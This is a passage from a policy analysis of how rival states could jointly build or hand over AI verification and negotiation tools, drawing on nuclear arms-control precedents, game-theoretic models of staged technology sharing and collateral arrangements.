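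The merger has one advantage in that it can also transfer knowledge and experience, which a leader cannot hand over in a file. Engineers who work together for three years pass on a good deal of both, and the leader cannot take it back if the partnership ends.

### Secret models

The joint laboratory is meant to remove the fear that a better model is hidden elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib argued that as long as the laboratory stays at the front of the field, each country knows it has the best AI because it has the laboratory's AI. Countries would lose that assurance if the laboratory fell behind.

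A secret national project could build on the joint laboratory's work. The country's engineers could bring the methods home, and its government would already have the base model. Suppose training the base model takes 100 units of computing power and another 5 would make it a much better negotiator. A country that hid 5 units would then be ahead in the talks on the strait, even though the joint laboratory had used 20 times as much computing power. Having two national versions would also make secret training harder to detect, since each country would have a legitimate reason to train its own copy further.

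A secret project can be revealed by the absence of its researchers from public work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. A joint laboratory would make such absences easier to notice, because the best researchers from both countries would know one another. This clue will be less useful if AI systems take over the research. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which machines do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A secret project would then mostly need chips, and the laggard would have to search for hidden data centres, the kind of checking the joint laboratory was supposed to make unnecessary.

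Still, the condition is stricter than necessary. In the longer bargaining game, the laggard had a reason to attack only if the leader's chance of winning a war would rise by more than about 0.16. A secret model that raised it by 0.05 would be unfair, but it wouldn't give the laggard a reason to attack. The joint laboratory helps because it limits the leader's advantage to whatever the leader has added in private.

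The laggard must also believe that the private addition is small. If it feared a hidden model worth the full rise of 0.5, it would need to be about 69% sure that no such model existed. A joint laboratory without inspections elsewhere might not provide that much confidence.

A breakup would also favour the side with more chips. Both countries would leave with the same model and similar knowledge, but the one with ten times the computing power could improve its copy much faster. An equal split of the machines would protect the laggard only if its half were on its own territory.

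### Working on verification alone

Two rivals could start with something much smaller than a merged laboratory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

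Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They then judged four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
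| Verification mechanisms | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable in many cases | Possible, through hardware details and site visits | Hidden backdoors |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Little, though states can bend standards in their own favour |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, but the effect may be small | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on how much it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, and backdoors |
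| Tests of AI abilities | Only indirectly | Yes, for methods that draw out a model's best performance | Depends on the subject | Small for shared test questions, larger for joint tests on real models |

Bucknall and colleagues found verification mechanisms and protocols less challenging than the other two areas because verification reveals little to a rival about how to build a better model. It usually confirms a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. They compared this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the cameras would show.

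Testing a model is more delicate because the tester has to find the best way to draw out its abilities, and the same technique may improve the rival's own systems. Telling a language model to "think step by step" began as one such technique, and some developers later built it into their products.

These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, not experimental results, and they concern checks on AI itself. A launcher detector for a missile treaty would do worse on secrecy, because engineers would need pictures of hidden launchers to train it and neither army would want to supply them. The two states could use pictures of retired launchers, but those would show little about current camouflage.

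### What rivals built for nuclear inspections

Both sides of an inspection have to trust the equipment. The inspected state fears that a device will record more than it should, while the inspectors fear that their host has rigged it to show compliance. Nuclear scientists worked on this problem in three projects that paired rivals or unequal partners.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 grew out of a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in 1974. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it had not entered into force, and American officials suspected that some Soviet tests were larger. They wanted to measure explosions with CORRTEX, a system that uses an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows how large the explosion was. Soviet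 officials preferred to rely on seismic waves.

Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada that August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. Each side brought its own instruments rather than building new ones together, and the two sides compared the results. The hosts could examine the visitors' equipment, partly because a cable so close to the bomb might pick up electrical signals that revealed something about its design. Under the treaty's 1990 protocol, the visitors had to bring duplicate sets, which let the hosts choose one for use and study the other.

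The experiment also gave American analysts a Soviet explosion of known size for comparison. Analysts who judged Soviet tests by Nevada standards had long tended to overestimate their size, because the rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under Semipalatinsk does. The treaty came into force in December 1990, and Soviet and later Russian teams monitored a few American tests under it. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October, so American teams never used their cable on a Soviet test under the treaty.

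The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked together on the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. The agency's inspectors were to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons was not reused in new ones, even while it still had the secret shape of a weapon part. The partners developed radiation detectors with an "information barrier", electronics that take a full measurement but show only a yes or a no. A green light might mean that a container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. Inspectors could first test the device on unclassified samples with the full readings visible, then close it before measuring the secret part. A Russian laboratory at Sarov built one version with American support and demonstrated it in 2009, but no treaty has used it.

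Britain and Norway started their own project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it get any, so British scientists could not let their partners learn how a warhead works. The two teams designed an information barrier together, with a radiation detector and a red and a green light, and kept the electronics simple enough for each team to check. In a 2009 exercise, they swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear power dismantling a warhead, and Britons played the inspectors. A harmless amount of radioactive cobalt stood in for the weapon material. No treaty has used this device either.

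The British and Norwegian case is the most encouraging one for a laggard. Norway knew far less about nuclear weapons than Britain did, but its engineers understood the device they would have to rely on because they had helped design it.

### From detectors to AI models

Designers can guard against rigged equipment by making many identical units and letting the inspectors choose at random. Suppose the host supplies ten units. The inspectors use one and take three others apart, and they can recognise a rigged unit once they open it. The host does best by rigging two, which gives it about a 13% chance that the inspectors use a rigged unit without finding one among the three they open, and about a 53% chance of being caught.

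Random selection does not help with a fault in the shared design, such as a launcher detector trained to miss one pattern of netting, because every unit would contain it. Britain and Norway could guard against this by keeping their device simple enough to check, but a large AI model is too complex for that.

The two states could agree on the training pictures, watch the training together and repeat it on a second set of machines. That would stop either side from swapping the model afterwards, but one of them might already have slipped a few misleading pictures into the collection. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification software in the open and paying outsiders who find faults. Open development would work well for a program that measures computing power, but a public launcher detector would let any army practise hiding its launchers from it.

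The 1988 experiment suggests another solution, in which each state would train its own detector on the shared pictures and an alarm from either detector would trigger an inspection. The leader would then gain nothing by making its detector miss its own launchers. However, if each detector gave a false alarm at 5% of innocent sites, the pair could give one at nearly 10%. The laggard would also still need to have learned enough to build a good detector.

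### Why bargaining tools are harder

Engineers from both countries can agree on what a good detector should report, because whether a launcher is under the netting is a question of fact. They have no such common standard for negotiating advice. In the talks over the strait, the best advice for one delegation may be to demand shipping rights that the other most wants to keep.

Building bargaining tools together would also pose the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues used, although they did not consider such tools. Negotiating skill seems to grow with a model's general ability, so joint work on it would tend to advance AI as a whole and help whichever side was behind. To train a delegate well, each government would have to contribute records of its past talks. A malicious rival could also plant a hidden bias in the shared model.

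Even an honest joint model would not keep the two sides equal. Each delegation would want to run its own copy on its own computers and would train it on its own intelligence about the other government. Stored experience alone could then make the two copies differ, as it did in Kong and colleagues' tariff game. Because both sides would know the shared model well, each could also rehearse against a close approximation of the other's delegate. If the leading side had ten times the computing power, it could rehearse ten times as often.

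Goldstein and Salib's plan for one base model and two national versions therefore works fairly well for bargaining, as long as both sides accept that private training will leave some gap between the versions. The plan is poorly suited to verification, because a treaty needs at least one version whose findings both sides accept.

Rivals could more easily build the neutral tools for a negotiation together. One candidate is the mediating system that Forethought sketched, since both sides would have to trust it with their secrets. Another is a shared model of the facts in dispute. In the Law of the Sea talks of the late 1970s, delegates from rich and poor countries came to rely on a computer model of deep-sea mining from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which estimated how different fees and taxes would affect a mining company's profits. Some delegates distrusted the model at first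 because it was American, and building it jointly might have prevented that. Such a model helps both sides see which deals are possible, while each still decides in private what to ask for.

### The open letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading American AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories feared that AI systems would soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

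In an open letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of frontier AI labs say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. In a statement that thezvi also quotes, OpenAI says it hopes to contribute to such work under American leadership.

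The letter requested a tool that would let one country confirm that another had slowed down. This is a verification tool, although the letter was about losing control of AI and its request did not mention bargaining tools or preventive attacks. The request also did not say whether China would help build the tool or only receive an American design. After 1988, a Soviet scientist could trust the American cable partly because he had seen it work next to his own instruments.

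IFP later turned the request into 23 recommendations. It listed several ways to check how a data centre uses its chips, including power meters, secure mechanisms inside the chips, and AI inspectors similar to the auditor Forethought sketched. Another is to rerun a random sample of computing jobs and check whether they match what the operator declared. If 1% of the jobs were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. None of these methods is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

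IFP mainly proposes a consortium of the US government, AI companies and charitable funders that would build prototypes and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. The consortium would also run a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that someone else had cheated. National AI institutes could take part. If a Chinese team joined, the contest could do some of what the British and Norwegian exercise did, by having each country's engineers attack and defend the same equipment.

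IFP wants the American and Chinese governments to discuss which verification technologies they would use, so that each can develop its own at home rather than build them together. In the same report, IFP recommends tighter chip controls and other measures that might stretch the American lead from about eight months to more than two years in the best case. IFP expects a longer lead to give Washington more time and a stronger negotiating position. But a longer lead could also enlarge the shift in power that a rival might fight to prevent.

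Engineers were already working on some of this before the letter. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could check an AI system without full access to it, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm amodo describes its pilot for rerunning computations on a rack of Nvidia chips, and a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well. The firm names the Joint Verification Experiment as a model, but neither project is run jointly by rival states.

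No joint technical work between the United States and China appears to have followed the letter. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official statements on the September dialogue, and none of them mentions such work. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He may therefore be slow to fund a shared measuring device, even though such a device is not regulation.

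It is also unclear who would do the work. The main American AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. They add that China has no equivalent centre because several ministries and agencies share the responsibility. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union could each send a team from their nuclear weapons programmes, with decades of experience in measuring explosions. If the Chinese government wanted to build an AI verifier with the Americans, it would first have to decide which of its agencies should send the engineers.

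## Handing the tools over in stages

A staged transfer requires less willingness to cooperate than a joint laboratory, where the two governments must work side by side. The leader hands over only one part at a time, and either side can stop if the other does.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling explained why it helps to proceed in stages, in a passage that *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2005) quotes. In his example, two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. The one that pays second can cheat, and fear of that may stop both from giving. If they divide the million into many small gifts, neither risks more than one gift at a time, and each can "try the other's good faith for a small price".

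Some invented numbers show the effect in the missile talks. The laggard wants the leader's verification tools, and the leader wants to inspect the laggard's bases. Each concession lowers the giver's payoff by 60 and raises the receiver's by 100. If the leader delivers everything and the laggard then turns the inspectors away, the leader has lost 60. If they split both concessions into 20 equal parts and exchange them one at a time, the leader loses only 3 before it notices and stops. Cheating also becomes less attractive, because a side that cheats with ten exchanges still to come avoids a loss of 3 now but gives up a net gain of 2 on each of those ten.

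Starting small can also show whether a partner is trustworthy. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models partners who do not know whether they can trust each other. In the best outcomes, the stakes start low and grow, and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) give the example of microcredit, where lenders gradually offer larger loans to borrowers with a good record.

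But an aggressive leader would deliver each small part on time until its advantage was decisive, just as a borrower who means to disappear with a large loan has good reason to repay the small ones first. The case for stages therefore has to rest mainly on how little each side can lose at a time.

### Stafford and Trager's model

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) contains the most relevant model of rivals sharing technology bit by bit. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not making bombs. The paper's results are provisional because it is a preliminary draft, and no published version seems to exist. It deals with AI in general and does not discuss bargaining or verification tools.

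Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and one of them starts ahead. Every period has the same steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew may turn out to be decisive. The race then ends, and the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later period. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be.
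4. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to give the other.

Without a deal, both states race, although in some cases a laggard that falls too far behind drops out. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and both go back to racing. The leader does not have to share the decisive discovery.

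The leader gains because it is sure to make the decisive discovery first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for the research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

Whether they accept depends on the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the states value a gain next period at 0.95 of the same gain now. Research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and a discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being decisive. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period, which goes entirely to the leader until the other state has the discovery too, and is then split equally. Each state's research causes expected accident damage of 0.25 a period to both. The winner of the race gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. The chances of winning below follow from the paper's rules but are not stated in it.

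| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | What the laggard prefers | What the leader prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Racing | Sharing |
| 2 | 24% | The deal | Sharing |
| 3 | 17% | The deal | Keeping its discoveries |

The arrangement works only at a gap of two. At a gap of one, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. At three or more, the leader has too little to fear from restarting the race, since it would probably win. Keeping a single discovery to itself brings the leader an extra 0.45 in every later period, worth about 9 in total, which outweighs that danger.

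Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on the other values. A laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race anyway if ordinary discoveries are worth little, but no gap is safe if they are worth a great deal. Less obviously, high stakes can help. When the loser of the race loses only 1 a period instead of 4, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share.

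The model gives a reason to doubt IFP's view that a longer American lead would improve the prospects for an agreement. A leader that is far ahead may be able to demand more, but it also has less reason to keep sharing after the deal is signed. The model cannot convert months of lead into a number of discoveries.

### Why sharing can hold where payment fails

Stafford and Trager also tested a deal in which the leader shares no knowledge and instead pays the laggard to stay out of the race. The leader would keep making discoveries while the laggard stood still. In the example above, a gap of two would grow to 12 after ten discoveries, and the laggard's chance of winning a race would fall from 24% to under 1%. By then the leader would have little reason to keep paying.

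The laggard would expect this and start racing again shortly before the payments were due to stop. The leader would expect that in turn and stop paying a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the leader would never make the first one. A single large payment at the start would fail too, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

Sharing avoids the problem because the gap doesn't grow. The laggard could resume the race in any period with the same 24% chance, so the leader always has the same reason to keep its side of the bargain. Stafford and Trager found that sharing works and payment fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far off. For some other parameter values, only payment works.

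Remote access to the leader's tools gives the laggard a useful service but teaches it nothing that would help it compete. As the tools improve, the laggard falls further behind and its threat to abandon the deal weakens. Handing over model weights and training methods in stages would preserve that threat. The leader would have to accept a rival that can still challenge it, because the laggard can rely on the deal only if it keeps that ability.

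The basic model also assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret. That possibility sometimes ruins the deal, but the laggard gains nothing by cheating if the decisive discovery is likely to take a long time, or if accidents are likely or very harmful.

In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on fixed dates. An unlucky leader may have nothing new to give, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating. With a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, a leader would make none in about 22% of three-period intervals. Stafford and Trager still found values for which the deal holds. Both results come from numerical searches, and in each case only one state could hide anything.

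### A race is not an attack

Stafford and Trager's model leaves conflict and sabotage for later work, so the laggard can only threaten to resume its research. In the missile talks, the laggard's threat would be to strike while it still could. That threat might also keep the leader sharing, but the arrangement would then depend on the danger of attack that it was supposed to remove.

The constant gap is less of a drawback than it may seem. If the odds of winning a war depended only on how many discoveries separate the two states, a constant gap would not weaken the laggard further. That is a large assumption, though, because one new discovery about finding launchers could matter more than five old ones about reading shipping records.

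The larger difficulty is that the leader keeps the decisive discovery, which is the sudden power shift the laggard fears. While the deal lasts, the chance of this shift is 4% a period (40% times 10%). The multi-year bargaining game described earlier gives a rough idea of the consequences if each period is a year and the discovery would raise the leader's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.8. The laggard would tolerate a chance of up to about 12% a year. At 4% it would wait, but the leader would have to give it about 76% of the territory each year in the meantime, compared with 63% if no such discovery were expected.

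So such a deal could prevent an attack while the decisive discovery seems distant. If both governments came to think the discovery was close, the leader would also have to share it or accept limits on its use.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs in stages, but the talks failed partly because it and the Soviet Union could not agree on which stage should come first. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and had about nine. On 14 June its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material, and spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the authority all its technical knowledge, but only after the control system was working.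 No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order. States would begin with a treaty banning atomic weapons and would destroy their existing ones within three months. Inspection and control would come afterwards.

Either order left one side badly exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and territory to foreigners and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the authority, and so to decide when the controls were good enough. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some, which it was. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet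 Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

In October 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban on atomic weapons and the controls take effect at the same time. This compromise was less fair than it looked, because the United States could have dismantled its roughly 50 bombs within months, while an inspection service for a country the size of the Soviet Union would have taken years to build. The Western powers rejected the proposal.

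Smaller matched steps might have narrowed the dispute. The United States could have dismantled one bomb for each group of mines that the Soviet Union opened to inspection. But American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb when Soviet engineers did not. A leader in AI tools would have the same advantage, because its researchers could rebuild a system it had promised to retire.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, the American study behind Baruch's plan, considered what would happen if the arrangement collapsed halfway. It recommended spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have plants of their own. By the same principle, each stage in a transfer of AI tools should leave both states in a position they can accept if it turns out to be the last.

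Probably no sequence would have worked in 1946. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and that August the US Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who reviewed the years from 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support. The December 1946 vote is an example, but it also shows that such support achieves little without the main rival's.

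### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 traded nuclear technology for restraint. Bromley and Brockmann (2025) describe it as a balance between disarmament, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses.

According to Stafford and Trager, by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty that would simply stop the bomb from spreading, with no provision for sharing. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them. Several of these countries were on a 1958 American intelligence list of those that could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the text from the second half of 1967. Article IV now commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, while countries without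 the bomb accept inspections.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here. They argue that the superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to a bomb, and that most of the others signed because they were not very close and wanted the technology. The historian Dane Swango disputes part of this. He argues that in 1968 the United States had not committed to helping countries that gave up the bomb, and that it also shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. But he also noted that both non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join without something in return.

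About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so, far fewer than President Kennedy warned of in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, since many capable countries, such as Germany and Japan, also had American protection. Countries that did not want a bomb were also the most willing to sign, so a low rate of cheating among members is weaker evidence that the treaty works than it seems.

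The evidence on assistance is mixed. According to several statistical studies that Stafford and Trager cite, countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and eventually to get them. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But one of these studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's test, most major suppliers would help only countries that belonged to a non-proliferation agreement, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of getting nuclear technology therefore persuaded some countries to join the treaty.

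These findings are consistent if help is dangerous by itself but useful when it is conditional on restraint. Even conditional help can fail. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The treaty has a serious limitation as a model for sharing AI tools between great powers, because it was a bargain between the superpowers and weaker states, and neither superpower had to accept a lower rank. The nuclear powers also promised to work towards disarmament but set no date for it, and more than half a century later they still have thousands of warheads. A laggard might reasonably conclude that it will never receive anything the leader puts off to an unspecified later stage.

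### Choosing the parts

A staged transfer of verification tools for the missile treaty might begin like this. The schedule is hypothetical.

| Leader hands over | Laggard does in return | What both check before going on |
|---|---|---|
| A program that compares factories' electricity use with their declared output | Declares its missile factories and opens one | Whether the program's findings match what visitors see |
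| An older launcher detector, trained for one region | Withdraws its launchers from that region | Whether the detector finds launchers that each side hides for the test |
| The current detector, with an update every three months | Accepts short-notice visits to its other bases | Whether updates arrive and inspectors get in |

Each part has to be small enough that either side could bear to lose it, but still useful on its own. Half the weights of a launcher detector wouldn't work, so this schedule divides the tools by region and by age. Bargaining tools are harder to divide. The leader might want to share its system for the tariff talks first and for the strait later, but a model that negotiates well over tariffs would probably negotiate well over the strait too. The leader could limit use more easily by giving access through a neutral host that accepts only questions about tariffs.

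*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI agreements and of controls built into chips, includes a test that can help decide the order in which to hand over the tools. It compares kinds of agreement by how much the first country to break one would improve its chance of winning the AI race, and the best kind is the one with the smallest gain. In a staged transfer, the test would be repeated at every stage. The schedule above does fairly well at the start, because a laggard that quit after receiving the electricity program would have gained almost nothing. It does worse at the end, when the laggard could take the current detector and bar the inspectors.

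As with the trigger for an escrow, the condition for each handover should be one that both sides can check. The leader's obligations should also cover its unreleased systems, because a schedule tied to public releases would leave it free to build up a lead between releases. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that could hold back their development to avoid a disaster. In the model, restraint was harder to sustain when a firm could hide new abilities until it released them, and the longer it could hide them, the larger the lead it could build before its rival reacted. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

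A single failure should not end the deal. In Stafford and Trager's basic model, one breach restarts the race permanently, which strongly deters cheating when nobody makes mistakes. But if each of 20 stages had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%. It would be better to pause the next handover, repeat the test and end the deal only after several failures, although this gives a cheater more time.

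### Keeping up with AI progress

Handing the tools over in small parts takes time. Twenty parts delivered three months apart would take five years, and the first would be obsolete long before the last arrived. The parts therefore have to get larger or come more often as the leader's tools improve.

Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. A rule such as "everything more than six months old" is simple, and it automatically includes improvements. But if the leader starts making discoveries twice as fast, a six-month delay will hold back twice as many, so a gap of two would become a gap of four. In the example, that is large enough for the leader to stop sharing, though faster research would also change which gaps are safe. It might be safer to base the delay on the difference between the two sides' systems on agreed tests, and shorten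 it as that difference grows.

The time available to catch a cheat may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI agreed between a leader and a follower six months behind. At first, a follower that secretly resumed its research would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so two years in, the follower would need less than six months. In the main example, after about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if monitoring cost twice as much.

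Those figures come from an illustrative scenario about a pause. A transfer of tools would probably face the same difficulty, because faster research gives both sides less time to discover a breach and respond. A yearly review might be adequate at first but too slow by the third year.

Giving the laggard chips at an early stage would make every later stage harder to police. In Gan's model, a laggard six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the laggard needed more computing power to run the tools, it could use chips on a neutral host until the inspections were working.

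### The last part

Two perfectly calculating governments would never begin the 20-part exchange described earlier. On the last part, a side that cheats saves 3 and risks nothing, because there is no further exchange to lose. Each side therefore expects the other to cheat on the twentieth part, so neither has anything to lose by cheating on the nineteenth, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

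A bonus for finishing can solve this. Duffy and colleagues describe a theory by Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews in which people contribute to a shared project in instalments. If the benefit jumps when the project is complete, the last instalment is worth making even though no later ones depend on it, and earlier ones can then be worth making too. In the missile talks, the leader could make a tariff cut take effect only when both sides had delivered the final part. If finishing was worth more than 3 to each of them, neither would cheat at the end.

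Duffy and colleagues tested the theory on groups of three people. Each person had six chips, worth 10 cents each if kept. A chip put into the common pot paid every member 5 cents, and a pot of 12 chips earned each member another 10 cents. People gave significantly more when they could contribute in four rounds instead of one. But the bonus made no critical difference to whether groups succeeded, and people gave just as generously at the start in games where they could not see what the others gave. So dividing the contribution helped, but apparently not for the reasons Schelling or Marx and Matthews had proposed. People playing for cents may also have been kinder than governments would be.

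The other remedy is to keep both sides from knowing which exchange will be the last. If there is at least a 60% chance after each exchange that another will follow, the expected gain from continuing is at least 3, so neither side does better by cheating. This works better for verification tools, which need updates throughout the treaty, than for a negotiating system, whose main use ends when the two sides sign.

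The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. This removed the risk of countries preparing for its expiry. But countries without nuclear weapons lost some leverage, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

Stafford and Trager's deal has no fixed end either, because nobody knows which discovery will be decisive. But the leader's researchers might come to believe that the decisive discovery was a few months away. The leader would then have little to lose by ending the exchange, and a laggard that suspected this would have little reason to delay an attack. At that point, only a penalty from outside the exchange, such as the loss of collateral, could hold the leader to its promise.

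## What would make breaking the promise costly or impossible

Collateral is something of value that a party loses if it breaks its promise. It deters a breach only if

chance of timely detection × loss > gain from the breach.

Suppose the leader would gain 100 by secretly keeping back a better launcher detector. The laggard has a 60% chance of finding out in time, in which case the leader forfeits collateral worth 200. The leader would lose 120 on average by cheating, which is more than it would gain, so it keeps its promise. If AI progress raises the gain to 300 and the collateral stays the same, the leader would gain more by cheating than it expects to lose. Better monitoring alone could not change this, because the leader would lose only 200 even if detection were certain. At 60% detection, the collateral would have to be worth more than 500 to deter cheating.

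Patell and Guest derived a simpler condition, which assumes that every breach is discovered and requires only that the collateral match the gain. Both versions assume that the leader keeps its gain even if the laggard discovers the breach. If the laggard found the hidden detector early enough to deprive the leader of its gain, a leader with 300 at stake would just break even.

Collateral is useful because the leader puts it up in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists what states could do after discovering a serious breach. They could stop complying themselves, impose sanctions or export controls, withdraw security guarantees, or attack. But other governments would have to agree on sanctions just when the leader was strongest, and an attack is what the offer was meant to prevent.

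### Collateral in other hands

Patell and Guest describe an arrangement in which the leader transfers money or other assets to a third party and gets them back only if it keeps its word. The same arrangement could back a promise to share tools. It has an advantage over a public pledge because it doesn't depend on voters caring whether their government broke its word to a rival.

The United States and Iran did something similar in January 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations. To end the hostage crisis, the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The bank paid nothing out until Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran. Iran also agreed to keep at least $500 million in a second account, in the Netherlands, to pay American claimants. The exchange of hostages for money was over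 within days, but Iran let the second account stay below the minimum from late 1992. This suggests that AI collateral could be hard to maintain, because the leader would have to keep adding to it as the gain from cheating grew.

It is hard to decide when to return the leader's deposit. If the date were fixed, the leader could wait for it and break the promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest holding the deposit for a long period after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI, which would give the laggard time to catch up or negotiate. They also suggest depositing something the leader can keep using. The leader could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and run them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The leader would never need the chips back, so the deposit could last as long as the promise.

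The size of the deposit is also a problem, because a small one would not deter an aggressive leader and no government would agree to a very large one. A fixed sum would matter less as AI made the leader richer, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government seems unlikely to give up military dominance to recover artefacts, even its founding documents.

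Chips do better on this point because their value rises with the value of AI. A leader that ran 30% of its AI work on chips abroad would lose that 30% if it broke the promise, however large its AI economy had become. But chips soon become outdated, so the leader would have to keep sending new ones, and a government preparing to break the promise could quietly stop. The agreement should therefore treat a missed delivery as a violation in itself.

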